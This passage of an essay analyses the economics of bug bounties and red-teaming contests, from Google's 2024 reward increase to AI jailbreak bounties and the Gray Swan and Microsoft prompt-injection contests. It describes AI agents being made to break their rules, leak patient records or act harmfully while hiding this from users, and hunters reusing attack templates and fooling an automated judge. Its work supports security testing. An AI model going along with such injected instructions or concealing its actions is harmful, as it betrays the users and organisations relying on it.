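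Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that small companies can therefore run useful programmes on modest budgets. But their average may hide large differences between hunters. HackerOne's programme managers told them that newcomers were the least sensitive to money, while the best hunters, who had plenty of other opportunities, were the most sensitive. Counting trivial and critical reports equally cannot test for this difference.

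### Google's 2024 increase

Google gave researchers a better opportunity to study the effects of reward size in July 2024, when it raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, which had hardly changed since 2013. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, using Google's own records. The maximum reward for running code on Google's servers through its most sensitive sites rose from $31,337 to $101,010, and for gaining unrestricted access to a database there, from $13,337 to $75,000. For the lowest-priority products, rewards for both kinds of flaw stayed at $1,337 to $5,000.

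The researchers counted confirmed vulnerabilities from January 2023 to December 2024, covering eighteen months before the increase and six months from July onwards. They removed duplicates and anything found through special grants or live events. This left 957 bugs from 487 hunters (the paper's monthly averages imply 927 bugs). For comparison, they used 367 bugs from two other Google programmes whose posted rewards had stayed about the same, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software.

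After the increase, Google received 12.94 more bugs a month, a rise of 37%. The average payment per bug nearly tripled, so the elasticity was about 0.2, similar to the HackerOne estimate. The response was stronger for some kinds of valuable bug. The researchers used three overlapping measures of value: the importance of the target, with "Tier 0" at the top; the severity of the attack; and whether Google's reviewers had marked the report as having exceptional merit. The last column of the table applies the formula for the cost of an extra flaw to their figures.

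| Type of bug | Bugs a month | Average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) | Cost per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 to 48.3 | $1,507 to $4,175 | 0.206 (0.088 to 0.451) | about $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 to 15.3 | $2,292 to $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) | about $17,100 |
| High merit | 1.5 to 4.7 | $5,064 to $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) | about $16,800 |
| Top tier | 0.33 to 3.33 | $7,417 to $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) | about $17,600 |

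Each extra bug cost almost the same in the three valuable groups, even though the elasticities differ by a factor of thirty. For top-tier bugs, nearly all of the $17,600 is the payment for the new bug, because Google had received so few before that it spent almost nothing on paying more for bugs it would have got anyway. For bugs of high or critical severity, the payment for the new bug is only about $7,600, and the other $9,500 comes from higher payments for bugs that Google could have expected at the old rates.

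These costs depend on which bugs Google wanted. Its total spending on the bugs in the study rose by about $148,000 a month. If Google had cared only about the top tier, it would have paid $49,500 for each of the three extra top-tier bugs it received a month. This calculation is harsh because it leaves out the other useful bugs Google received, but it shows why an organiser might raise rewards only for the flaws it most wants.

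### Who found the extra bugs

Hunters who had taken part before the increase found many of the additional top-tier and high-merit bugs. They seem to have moved from less valuable targets, since the share of bugs in Tier 2, the third-highest tier, fell by about half. This shift helps an organiser even if the total number of bugs does not change, because staff also have to triage middling reports.

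The rest of the gain came from newcomers. About as many people submitted a first report each month as before, but the best of them found more bugs. Wang and colleagues compared how many bugs people found in their first six months and saw a group of highly productive newcomers after the increase, so a single exceptional person does not explain the result. None of the most productive newcomers had come from Google's other programmes.

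The researchers explain this by distinguishing professional hunters from incidental ones, who come across a flaw while using a product for something else. An incidental hunter needs enough money to make writing the report worthwhile, but paying more than that has little effect. A professional compares what different companies pay before choosing where to spend the next few months. Most participants are incidental hunters, which would explain why the overall elasticity is low while the elasticity for the hardest bugs is high.

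The data cannot show why the newcomers were productive or where they came from. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers or willing to work harder for more money. They may also have left other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost some of what Google gained. Wang and colleagues knew of no other large programme that raised its rewards in the same period, so Google became more attractive relative to its rivals. If every company had tripled its top rewards that July, each would probably have gained less than Google did.

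### Did the higher rewards cause the increase?

The rise in top-tier bugs is too large to be explained by chance, but its size is very uncertain. Google received only six such bugs in the 18 months before July 2024, then 20 in the next six months. With the same average payments, the elasticity would have been about 11 if Google had received four bugs in the earlier period, and about 5 if it had received eight.

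To test whether the rewards were responsible, the researchers fitted one line to the monthly counts before July 2024 and another to those afterwards. A jump between the lines would suggest an immediate response, and a steeper second line would suggest a gradual one. For all bugs together, the estimated jump was 10.08 a month, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 8 to a rise of 28 (*p* = 0.27). The second line was less steep than the first, but not significantly. The jump in top-tier bugs was significant (2.34 a month, *p* = 0.028). The jump in high-merit bugs was not quite significant (*p* = 0.067), and the result for severe bugs was not close to significant.

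This is a demanding test, because hunters can take months to find a serious flaw and may not hear about a reward increase immediately. Simply comparing the averages before and after July showed significant increases in every group, while the comparison programmes had no significant change in any type of bug. But something else that happened in the second half of 2024 could also have raised the averages.

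In October 2024 Google also opened a separate bounty for its Cloud products, which had accounted for about 40% of the bugs in the main programme. The researchers kept Cloud bugs in the data throughout, but the launch may have attracted attention that the higher rewards alone would not have. When they removed every Cloud bug, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. The disappearance is hard to interpret because in December Google gave a large grant to a few of its top hunters, which drew them away from ordinary searching in the main programme.

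The average payment is also an awkward measure of price. It rose by 76% in the comparison programmes, where posted rewards had not changed, presumably because hunters found more valuable bugs. This probably also explains part of the rise in the main programme. Dividing the change in findings by the change in payments gives an elasticity of 0.14 for the comparison programmes, close to the main programme's 0.21, even though their rewards had not increased. The comparison estimate has a very wide interval, from about −0.7 to 1.8, but the similarity is a reason not to read much into the overall figure. Using posted rewards would avoid the problem. The maximum reward for the top tier rose by 222%, which would put the top-tier elasticity at around 4.

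The tiers may have shifted. Google's old reward table put applications that could lead to the takeover of a Google account in its top column, whereas the new one put Tier 0 sites and flaws with global impact there. If reviewers placed bugs in high tiers more readily under the new table, some of the apparent gain would be relabelling. Relabelling could also explain why the third tier shrank while the top two grew. The distribution of severity ratings, which describe the attack rather than its target, changed much less (*p* = 0.052). The increase in high-merit reports is harder to explain as relabelling, since merit was a separate judgement about the report.

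There is fairly good evidence that higher rewards brought Google more of its most valuable bugs, but only weak evidence that they increased the total number. The effect may also have been partly temporary. Top-tier and high-merit bugs appeared to tail off later in 2025, possibly because hunters had already found the easier ones. Raising rewards can bring in a backlog of flaws that nobody had previously thought worth the effort. If that happened here, an elasticity measured over the first six months would overstate the lasting response.

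### Turning an elasticity into a price

An organiser that knows roughly what a flaw is worth can use the elasticity to choose a reward. Let *W* be the value of a valid report to the organiser after the cost of triage, and *e* the elasticity. The organiser gains *W* − *R* from each report. Raising *R* slightly brings in more reports but reduces the gain on every one of them. If *e* is the same at every price, these effects balance at

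*R* = *W* × *e* ÷ (1 + *e*)

With an elasticity of 0.2, the organiser should pay a sixth of what the flaw is worth, or $10,000 for a flaw worth $60,000. For the same flaw, the right reward would be about $34,000 with an elasticity of 1.34, as Google saw for high-merit reports, and about $53,000 with an elasticity of 7.24. This supports the way Google raised its rewards, with large increases for flaws that take a professional months to find and little change for those that people report anyway.

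The formula's accuracy depends on its two inputs. The interval for top-tier bugs runs from 2.20 to 32.44, which would put the reward between $41,000 and $58,000. That range is narrow enough to be useful, but the range for high-merit reports is wider, from $16,000 to $51,000. An AI company would also struggle to estimate *W*, because much of the damage from a jailbreak could fall on people who are not its customers. A company that counts only its own losses will offer too little to protect them.

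### Rewards that rise until someone reports

An organiser could also find out what price hunters need by starting the reward low and raising it until somebody reports a flaw, then lowering it and starting to raise it again. Stuart Schechter proposed this for software in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002). In *Bug Auctions* (2004), Andy Ozment argued that this scheme is best understood as an auction, and used auction theory to improve its design.

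A rising reward can cost the organiser less than a fixed one because it can pay less for flaws that are easier to find. Suppose a product has four flaws, which would cost hunters $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $8,000 to find. A fixed reward has to reach $8,000 to attract reports of all four, for a total of $32,000. If hunters compete and each flaw sells for little more than it costs to find, a rising reward could buy all four for about $15,000.

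Schechter also saw the price as a way to measure security. If a company has offered $50,000 for months and nobody has claimed it, finding another flaw probably costs hunters more than $50,000 on average. Customers could use that figure to compare rival products. They cannot do this with a count of repaired flaws, because a product with 200 repairs may be very bad or may have been tested very thoroughly.

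An unclaimed $50,000 reward suggests that a flaw costs at least that much to find only if capable people know about the offer, are allowed to take part and trust the organiser to pay. They must also have no better use for the flaw, because a hunter who can sell it for $200,000 will leave the reward unclaimed however easy the search was. This cost estimate is also an average. If an attempt costs $5,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, a flaw costs $50,000 on average, but one attacker in ten will find it on the first attempt, for $5,000.

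Rising rewards also tempt hunters to hold a flaw back until the price improves. The risk is that somebody else reports it first. If the reward is *R* and rises by *g* each week, waiting another week pays when the chance of losing the flaw to someone else is below

*g* ÷ (*R* + *g*)

When a reward stands at $10,000 and rises by $1,000 a week, a hunter will delay reporting a flaw if the weekly risk of someone else reporting it first is below 9%. At a risk of 5%, it makes sense to wait nine weeks, until the reward reaches $19,000. There is a 37% chance that someone else will report the flaw in that time, and attackers may find it too.

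The delay is limited in this example because $1,000 becomes a smaller proportion of the reward as the reward rises. If the reward rose by 10% a week instead, the threshold would stay at 9%, and a hunter facing a 5% risk would wait until the reward stopped rising. An organiser that wants prompt reports should therefore raise the reward by small fixed amounts and set a cap. Competition also encourages prompt reporting, but it helps least with flaws that only one person has the skill to find, which are the most valuable to the organiser and the safest to hold back.

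Applying the scheme to AI models would bring further difficulties. A hunter with ten variants of a jailbreak could submit one each time the reward recovered, unless the company's response to the first also stopped the others. Holding back is also less risky in programmes that admit only selected people, because hunters have fewer competitors. But companies replace their models every few months, and a jailbreak may fail on the next version, so hunters have a reason to report quickly that they lack with most software flaws.

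A universal jailbreak is one of the better candidates for measuring robustness by price. A company can set the same questions for each new model and see how high the reward must go before someone gets the model to answer them. AI companies have raised their rewards for universal jailbreaks, but not under a published rule for such a test, so the amounts are weak evidence of how hard their models are to break.

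### What AI companies have offered

The highest rewards at Anthropic and OpenAI have risen considerably since 2023:

| Programme | Date | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | 2024 | $15,000 |
| | 2025 | $25,000 |
| | Current programme | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Before July 2026 | $25,000 |
| | July 2026 | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, security flaws | April 2023 | $20,000 |
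| | March 2025 | $100,000 |
| | November 2026 | $172,000, including bonuses |

Anthropic changed the task somewhat each time it raised its maximum reward. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the $15,000 maximum for attacks on an unreleased safety system, in high-risk areas that included weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic (2025) then offered up to $25,000 for breaking a new version of its Constitutional Classifiers, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The current rules, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, offer up to $35,000 for jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats.

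Stronger safeguards could cancel out much of an increase like this. In a hypothetical example, a hunter with a 20% chance of winning $15,000 can expect $3,000 on average. If better classifiers cut that chance to 9%, a $35,000 reward is worth about $3,150 to the same hunter, and the search may take longer. A company that keeps improving its defences has to keep raising its rewards to hold hunters' interest.

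Both companies can now pay for partial success. Anthropic scales its reward by how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward to $50,000 in July 2026, it said it might also give smaller awards for "partial wins". A method that gets the model to answer four of the five questions could therefore earn a smaller award, though OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much.

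OpenAI offers its largest rewards for security flaws in its services, and most of these flaws resemble ordinary software bugs. In *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), OpenAI raised the maximum reward for exceptional critical findings from $20,000 to $100,000 and introduced temporary bonuses for particular kinds of flaw. Like Google's earlier increase, this one was concentrated at the very top of the reward range.

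In November 2026, OpenAI kept the base reward for an exceptional finding at $100,000, but the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. If OpenAI's hunters respond as weakly as those on HackerOne, quadrupling the reward would bring in 30% to 60% more findings, depending on how quickly the response weakens as rewards rise, and would make the programme five to six times as expensive. OpenAI may get a better return if the new amounts are high enough to attract professionals who had previously ignored the programme.

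Some of the increase may also compensate outsiders for flaws becoming harder to find. OpenAI's engineers use its own models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities, and OpenAI announced in the same month that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff in testing its defences. Every flaw they find is one fewer for outsiders, or a duplicate if an outsider reports it later. Hunters also have AI tools that make searching easier, so it is hard to say whether the work has become more or less profitable.

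OpenAI attached three kinds of bonus to the new rewards. One multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report, which gives hunters a reason to spend another day on a reliable demonstration that isolates the bug and shows its effects. That extra day earns the most for the most serious flaws, because their base rewards are highest. OpenAI also set aside money for short campaigns on newly launched features, where flaws should be easier to find because few people have looked.

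The third bonus rewards loyalty and grows as hunters move up through five tiers. This raises pay for experienced hunters, who found many of Google's extra high-value bugs, and makes it more expensive for them to switch to another company. It does less to attract skilled newcomers choosing between OpenAI and a rival. Productive newcomers were the other source of Google's gain, though the higher base rewards may be enough to attract them.

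OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports awaiting a decision. Hunters who had received a bounty in the 30 days before the announcement got the difference if the new rates would have paid them more. This was fair to people who had reported shortly before the increase. It may also discourage hunters from holding back reports in future, because a hunter who expects another increase soon can report now and still benefit. However, a hunter whom OpenAI paid 31 days before the announcement received nothing extra, and OpenAI has not promised to backdate future increases.

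No published study has measured how hunters' findings responded to any of these increases at AI companies. Wang and colleagues do not establish how the new AI programmes and reward increases of 2025 affected Google's results. They did see more high-merit bugs that year in the programme for abuse of Google's products, mostly in AI products newly added to its scope. This suggests that giving hunters new things to search can produce good reports, but it does not show how much the size of the reward mattered.

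The software evidence probably applies best to universal jailbreaks. Like Google's top-tier bugs, they take skilled people a long time to find, so a large increase in the reward could have a strong effect. The effect may be weaker if companies that raise their rewards at around the same time, as they have been doing, are mostly bidding for the same small group of specialists. It may also be weaker because Anthropic and OpenAI select the participants in these programmes, so newcomers can respond to a higher reward only if the company lets them in. For ordinary jailbreaks, which people already post online for free, a higher reward would probably attract many more copies of familiar tricks and few new ones.

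Published maximums are a poor guide to what hunters expect to earn. Google more than tripled its top maximum, but its average payment for a top-tier bug rose by a factor of 2.2. OpenAI's public safety programme offers up to $7,500, but its recent payments reportedly averaged $250. If hunters judge a programme by what it has paid their friends, raising the maximum without raising actual payments will achieve little.

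OpenAI's biology programme could have provided a cleaner test of reward size than most. On 9 July 2026 the company doubled the reward for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and it kept GPT-5.5 open until 27 July, which allowed a comparison of attempts on the same model before and after the increase. But eighteen days is a short time in which to find a universal jailbreak, and hunters could attack a newer model for the same money. OpenAI would have learned more about the effect of the extra $25,000 if it had kept both models open together for longer and raised the reward for only one.

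## Dividing a prize pool

A company that pays a fixed price per flaw cannot know its total bill beforehand, because the bill depends on how many flaws hunters find. With AI models, that number can be very large. In one contest in spring 2025, hunters made AI agents break their rules more than 62,000 times. At $250 each, the minimum payment in OpenAI's safety programme, these would have cost $15.5 million. The contest paid out $171,800, because the sponsors had fixed the total in advance.

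A bounty programme would have rejected most of those successes as duplicates, but somebody would have had to decide which ones. An organiser with a prize pool can worry less about this, because paying twice for the same weakness reduces the other hunters' shares without raising the organiser's bill. A badly drawn rule on duplicates costs the hunters money instead, and hunters who spent a week on a single difficult attack while others submitted fifty easy ones lose the most.

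In return, the organiser commits to paying even if the results are poor. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) shows one way to limit this risk. The company promised $10,000 to the four best teams in a contest to hijack an AI email assistant, but kept the right to extend the contest if at least 10% of its levels had been solved by no more than a few teams.

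### What contest theory predicts

In a contest everyone pays for their own effort, and only the winners get anything back. In a simple model, *n* equally skilled hunters compete for one prize, *V*. Each chooses an amount of effort, *x*, measured in dollars, and has a chance of winning equal to their share of everyone's effort. If the rivals put in *S* between them, a hunter can expect to gain

*V* × *x* ÷ (*x* + *S*) − *x*

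More effort improves the hunter's chances, but by less and less. If all the hunters reason in this way, each of them stops at

*x* = *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*²

With a prize of $100,000 and ten hunters, each hunter puts in $9,000 of effort. The winner comes out $91,000 ahead, and the other nine lose $9,000 each. With 400 hunters, each puts in about $249 of effort, and 399 of them lose it. The average profit per hunter falls from $1,000 to about 60 cents.

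Increasing the number of hunters from 10 to 400 raises total effort by only 11%, from $90,000 to $99,750, and cuts the average effort per hunter from $9,000 to about $250. If the most valuable flaw takes $5,000 of work to find, any of the ten might find it, but none of the 400 would search for long enough.

The model leaves out luck, which can make a crowd more useful. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani studied 9,661 software contests and found that people put in less effort when they faced more rivals, but that a larger field was more likely to include somebody with an exceptional solution. The loss of effort mattered more when problems were fairly predictable, while the best result improved with more entrants when problems were highly uncertain.

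If each of 100 hunters has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If 300 more people join and everyone's individual chance halves because they work less, the overall chance still rises to 87%. An open contest therefore suits a search in which nobody knows what will work, such as Anthropic's February 2025 universal jailbreak challenge. It suits routine testing of a weak model less well, because more effort reliably produces more findings in that case. The software contests also rewarded the best solution to a problem, whereas many AI contests reward the number of successes, so their results apply better to the search for one outstanding attack.

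The organiser must also choose between one large prize and several smaller ones. Moldovanu and Sela analysed this choice in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001). In their model, contestants differ in ability, each knows only their own, and the best performance always wins. The organiser has a fixed sum and wants as much total effort as possible. One prize is best unless each extra hour of work is harder for a contestant than the last, in which case several prizes may be better.

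In this model, a second prize encourages middling contestants, who have little hope of coming first, but it also leads the strongest to ease off, because missing first place matters less to them. When each extra hour of work is harder than the last, the strongest contestants are already working so hard that a larger first prize gets little more effort out of them, and the organiser does better to encourage the middling ones.

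Most hunters probably meet the condition that favours several prizes, which is that extra time gets harder to spare the longer they work. Someone with a job can easily spare a few evenings, but a fourth week of work would mean taking unpaid leave. Hunters who dislike risk would also prefer more prizes, though the model ignores this preference. The case for several prizes is weaker if the organiser wants one outstanding attack, because the smaller prizes mainly motivate people who are unlikely to find it.

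### $100,000 and 400 hunters

The payout rules are easier to compare when hunters differ in skill. Suppose 400 people enter a contest with a $100,000 pool, and each success at making a model break its rules counts as one "break". Ten are specialists who could each make 300 breaks in the time available, 90 are capable hunters who could each make 50, and 300 are beginners who could each make five, for a total of 9,000 breaks. The table shows what each hunter can expect to earn if nobody changes how hard they work.

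| | Specialist | Capable hunter | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the time spent | $4,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Winner takes all | $10,000 on average | almost nothing | nothing |
| Ten prizes of $10,000 | $10,000 | almost nothing | nothing |
| Equal pay per break | $3,333 | $556 | $56 |

If the hunter with the most breaks wins the whole pool, only the specialists have a financial reason to enter. Nine of the ten specialists will each lose $4,000 worth of time, so those who need a steady income may stay away too. Those who compete must attempt the difficult targets, because all their serious rivals will have broken the easy ones. A hunter who falls far behind has no reason to continue.

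Ten equal prizes remove most of the risk for the specialists, but also much of their reason to work. Each only needs to beat the eleventh-placed hunter, who will make about 50 breaks, so a specialist could stop at 60 and still expect $10,000. If several did so, some of the capable hunters would see a chance of winning a prize and work harder. Unequal prizes, say from $30,000 for first place down to $2,000 for tenth, would give the specialists a reason to keep going.

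Equal pay per break gives everyone except the specialists a reason to enter. At $11.11 a break, each specialist earns $667 less than their time is worth. If five of them leave, pay rises to $13.33 a break and the other five just cover their costs. If all ten stay, a specialist who makes 100 extra breaks collects about $1,060 more, all of which comes out of the other hunters' shares.

The three rules also encourage different submissions. With equal pay per break, an attack that takes six minutes earns as much as one that takes six hours, so hunters look for the easiest targets and reuse whatever works. Ranking people by their number of breaks also encourages this, until the leaders run out of easy targets. If judges gave the whole $100,000 to the best attack, hunters would have no reason to submit the other 8,999.

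### Gray Swan's contests

Gray Swan, the company behind the $300,000 contest that opened in October 2026, has run most of the large contests of this kind. In its first, held in September and October 2024, 631 participants made 100,000 attempts to jailbreak 25 models for $40,000 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2024). By December 2026, the company had held 19 contests and paid participants more than $1 million, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

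The best documented is the spring 2025 contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April. The sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hunters attacked AI agents in simulated workplaces, trying for example to make a medical clerk reveal another patient's records. Gray Swan hid the models' names and released new target behaviours in four weekly waves. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* sets out how it divided the money:

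| Prize | Total | How hunters earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings by number of breaks | $86,000 | Top 40 in each of the first two waves, top 60 in the third and top 100 overall |
| Shared pools | $45,000 | Equal pay per break from three pools of $15,000 |
| First-break bounties | $25,800 | $300 for being first to break a model on every behaviour in a wave |
| Over-refusals | $10,000 | $500 each for the 20 people who reported the most refusals of harmless requests |
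| Newcomers | $5,000 | $100 each for the first 50 new hunters to make a break |

Half of the money depended on rank, and about a quarter was paid out equally for each break. A hunter could be credited with only one break for each behaviour on each model. Without that limit, someone could have submitted the same successful attack hundreds of times. Gray Swan also allowed only one registration per person, because a person with a second account could have got round the limit.

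Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 behaviours from 22 models, and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Participants broke every model many times and elicited every behaviour.

The shared pools show how far pay can fall when hunters find more breaks than the organiser expects. In the rules' example, $15,000 was split among 3,000 breaks, or $5 each. But only the first 15,000 breaks counted, and at that limit each was worth $1. Spread over all 62,000 breaks, the $45,000 comes to 72 cents each. Hunters also had to earn at least $100 across all the prizes to be paid, though smaller amounts carried over to future contests. At $1 a break, someone who won nothing else needed 100 breaks. This helps to explain why only 161 people, about one participant in twelve, received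 cash.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller, harder contest on indirect prompt injection. To succeed, hunters generally had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from its user. The contest lasted three weeks and had a prize pool of $40,000. Excluding exact duplicates, 464 participants held 271,588 chats with 13 models and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 were successful attacks. The paper analyses the attacks and not the prizes, so its results describe how people behaved in a contest with a fixed pool but do not link that behaviour to a particular way of dividing it.

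The two pools were very different in size, but each came to about $86 per participant. This may well be a coincidence, although it is also what would happen if people kept joining until the average reward fell to what a typical entrant thought worthwhile. By contrast, the 2024 contest came to $63 per participant, and Microsoft's email contest to only about $12. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) counts 839 participants in Microsoft's contest, who submitted 208,095 different attack prompts for a share of $10,000 that only four teams could win. Many presumably took part for learning, enjoyment or recognition. Microsoft also invited the winners to present at an academic conference.

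For its October 2026 contest, Gray Swan raised the prize pool for indirect prompt injection to $300,000, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn wrote while the contest was still running and does not report the results or how the prizes were divided. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people were now both able and willing to attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

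If Fredrikson is right, a larger pool could have a strong effect. In the simple model, each hunter's effort rises in proportion to the prize and rises further when there are fewer rivals. With 464 participants, a $300,000 pool would average $647 each, seven and a half times as much as in the earlier contest. The larger pool might also attract enough new people to bring the average back down. How Gray Swan divided the money probably affects whether those newcomers would be specialists or beginners.

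### What people did for the money

None of these contests randomly assigned hunters to different prize rules. Their results show what people did under one set of rules, but only theory and a few comparisons suggest what they would have done under another.

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the chats, submissions and successes. They averaged about 150 successful attacks each, while the other 414 participants averaged between two and three. In spring 2025, the ten highest-ranked hunters made about 14% of the breaks and received $53,700, or 31% of the money, according to Gray Swan (2025).

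Contest theory predicts this sort of concentration, since rankings give weaker hunters little reason to persist. But the top 100 hunters on HackerOne also submitted more than half of its reports, even though each valid finding there earns its own reward. Differences in skill and free time could produce the same pattern under any payment rule. Whatever the cause, losing a dozen of the best hunters would hurt the organiser more than losing several hundred others.

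Gray Swan also offered the ten hunters with the most breaks fast-tracked job interviews with the company and the UK AI Security Institute. Croft reports in *Agent Red-Teaming* that Gray Swan had hired or contracted more than fourteen winners from its contests. For a skilled hunter, the prospect of regular work may well be worth more than the $2,000 for first place overall. But hunters who join the organiser's staff may no longer compete.

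Five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, and Gray Swan separated them by speed. Since 924 is exactly 21 times 44, they had probably succeeded at every behaviour on all the models that counted for the ranking. Speed also decided who won the first-break bounties and, because of the cap, which breaks earned a share of the pools. Wyatt Walls, who finished second, said that the prompts were "not best practice" but good enough to fool a leading model. This is one person's account, but it fits the incentives, since nobody earned more for making a successful attack clearer or more reliable.

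The first-place prize was also small compared with what hunters could earn from the other prizes. The hunter in fourth place earned the most, $9,262, of which only $1,250 was for the overall ranking. The winner of the ranking received $7,332 in all. Unlike a single prize, splitting the money gave people who were behind in one category a reason to continue in another.

### One attack, many breaks

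In all the contests, hunters could earn credit for the same idea on several targets. Zou and colleagues describe one attack template in which a hunter only had to change the harmful request. Across five models from three companies, it succeeded on 33% to 58% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model. At 58%, one template would earn about 25 breaks on a model with all 44 behaviours. The limit of one break per behaviour and model stopped hunters from resubmitting an identical success, but not from earning credit for the same trick on every behaviour.

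Dziemian and colleagues looked for near-copies by grouping successful attacks with very similar embeddings, and kept only groups that covered at least three scenarios. The largest of the five groups had 63 attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Four of the groups each came from a single person, so most of this copying was hunters reusing their own attacks rather than each other's.

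The five groups together contain 117 attacks, less than 5% of the 2,679 in the collection that the researchers built from the contest. This share probably understates reuse, because the collection included at most nine attacks for each scenario on each model, and the method missed copies within a scenario and attacks that used the same idea in different words. The figures show that reuse happened and could be very productive, but they don't measure how much of the prize money went to repeated ideas.

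Reuse may also explain why hunters kept succeeding throughout the contest, whereas in software the easy bugs run out and hunters move elsewhere. The number of successes on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end, and grew faster on some models around the time that hunters discovered widely effective templates. The organisers did not repair the models during the contest, so a hunter could succeed with a weakness that another had already used. A steady flow of successes is therefore poor evidence that additional hunters are still finding new weaknesses.

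Reusing attacks across models can help the organiser by showing which weaknesses the models share. The researchers reran the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks in the collection that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The organisers therefore learned more from one successful attack on the hardest model than from many on an easy one.

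This pattern also gives hunters a reason to start with a hard model. At those rates, someone who beat Opus could try the same attack on the other 12 models and expect five to ten more successes for very little extra work. But they would have to beat Opus first. About one in 200 attempts on Opus succeeded, and many people would stop well before making that many.

### Did hunters prefer easy models?

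Equal pay per break should draw hunters towards weak models. In spring 2025, hunters broke Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, once in every 15 chats, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, the strongest, once in every 68. A hunter attacking Llama could therefore collect breaks more than four times as fast as one attacking Claude.

In Gray Swan's figures, the three most robust models received 64% more chats than the three weakest. The limit of one break per behaviour and model may explain this. Once hunters had broken Llama on every behaviour, they could earn nothing more from it, so those competing for a high rank had to turn to the Claude models. Hard models also take more attempts per success, so they would receive more chats even if hunters broke each model the same number of times. The chat counts do not show which models hunters chose first or how many hunters gave up.

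Dziemian and colleagues found the opposite. Hunters made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, and 12,000 on Opus. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the weaker ones did not clearly attract more people. The contest's design partly explains this even spread. Gray Swan gave each model a random name for each participant, so hunters did not know which models were weak when they started. It also listed the models alphabetically by those names, so the default selection was effectively random.

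The number of attempts may differ because hunters stayed longer with a model once their attacks began to succeed. This difference had a large effect on the findings. Based on the published success rates, Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for about 1,670 successful attacks, nearly a fifth of the total, and Opus for about 60. If the organiser had paid the same amount for each success, it would have spent about 28 times as much on the weakest model as on the strongest.

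Hunters also exploited the organisers' checks. One goal in the spring 2025 contest was to make an agent answer in French, against its instructions. A participant asked it to repeat "week-end", which is also a French word, a hundred times, and the automated judge accepted the result. Zou and colleagues found several such entries in a subset they checked by hand, but do not estimate how common they were.

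Many successful attacks from the later contest failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same models, although those that had worked against Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it, so they could repeat an attack until it worked once. A contest could adopt a success threshold like the one in OpenAI's bounty by rerunning each submission several times. This would cost more in computing but would stop hunters from earning money through persistence alone.

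### Paying more for what few others can do

Microsoft's email contest gave more points for difficult levels without requiring Microsoft to decide in advance which levels were difficult. Each level combined a scenario, a model and a defence. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025), teams earned bonus points for being among the first to solve a level and for solving levels that few others solved. A level that everyone could solve therefore did little to separate the leading teams.

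An organiser could apply the same idea to a shared pool by giving each model an equal part of the money and dividing that part among the hunters who break it. If Gray Swan had divided its $45,000 equally among the 22 models, and hunters had behaved the same way, each break would have earned $1.27 on the strongest model and 41 cents on the weakest. Hunters would then have earned 1.4 times as much per chat on the weakest model as on the strongest, instead of 4.4 times as much. But this split would not have stopped them from reusing one template on many behaviours. To prevent that, the organiser would have to recognise similar attacks and pay less for each repetition. Novelty pay had weak results in the Mannheim experiments, which is a reason to try this on a small scale first.

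Paying for rarity also has drawbacks. Hunters cannot know what a break will earn until the contest ends, which makes it harder to decide whether a week's work is worthwhile. They have more reason to keep useful methods secret, since each person who copies a method reduces its payout. A target may rarely be broken because of problems such as a fault in the simulated environment or a judge that rejects valid attacks. The rule then encourages people to waste time on that target.

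Some contests don't use counts to award prizes. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* describes a small contest at a hackers' conference that offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks its judges found most interesting. The company chose this rule so that creativity and persistence would matter more than being first. With four prizes, a hunter gains little by submitting fifty versions of one trick. Judges could not have read all 62,000 breaks from the spring 2025 contest, but they could have compared one or two chosen by each of the 2,000 participants.

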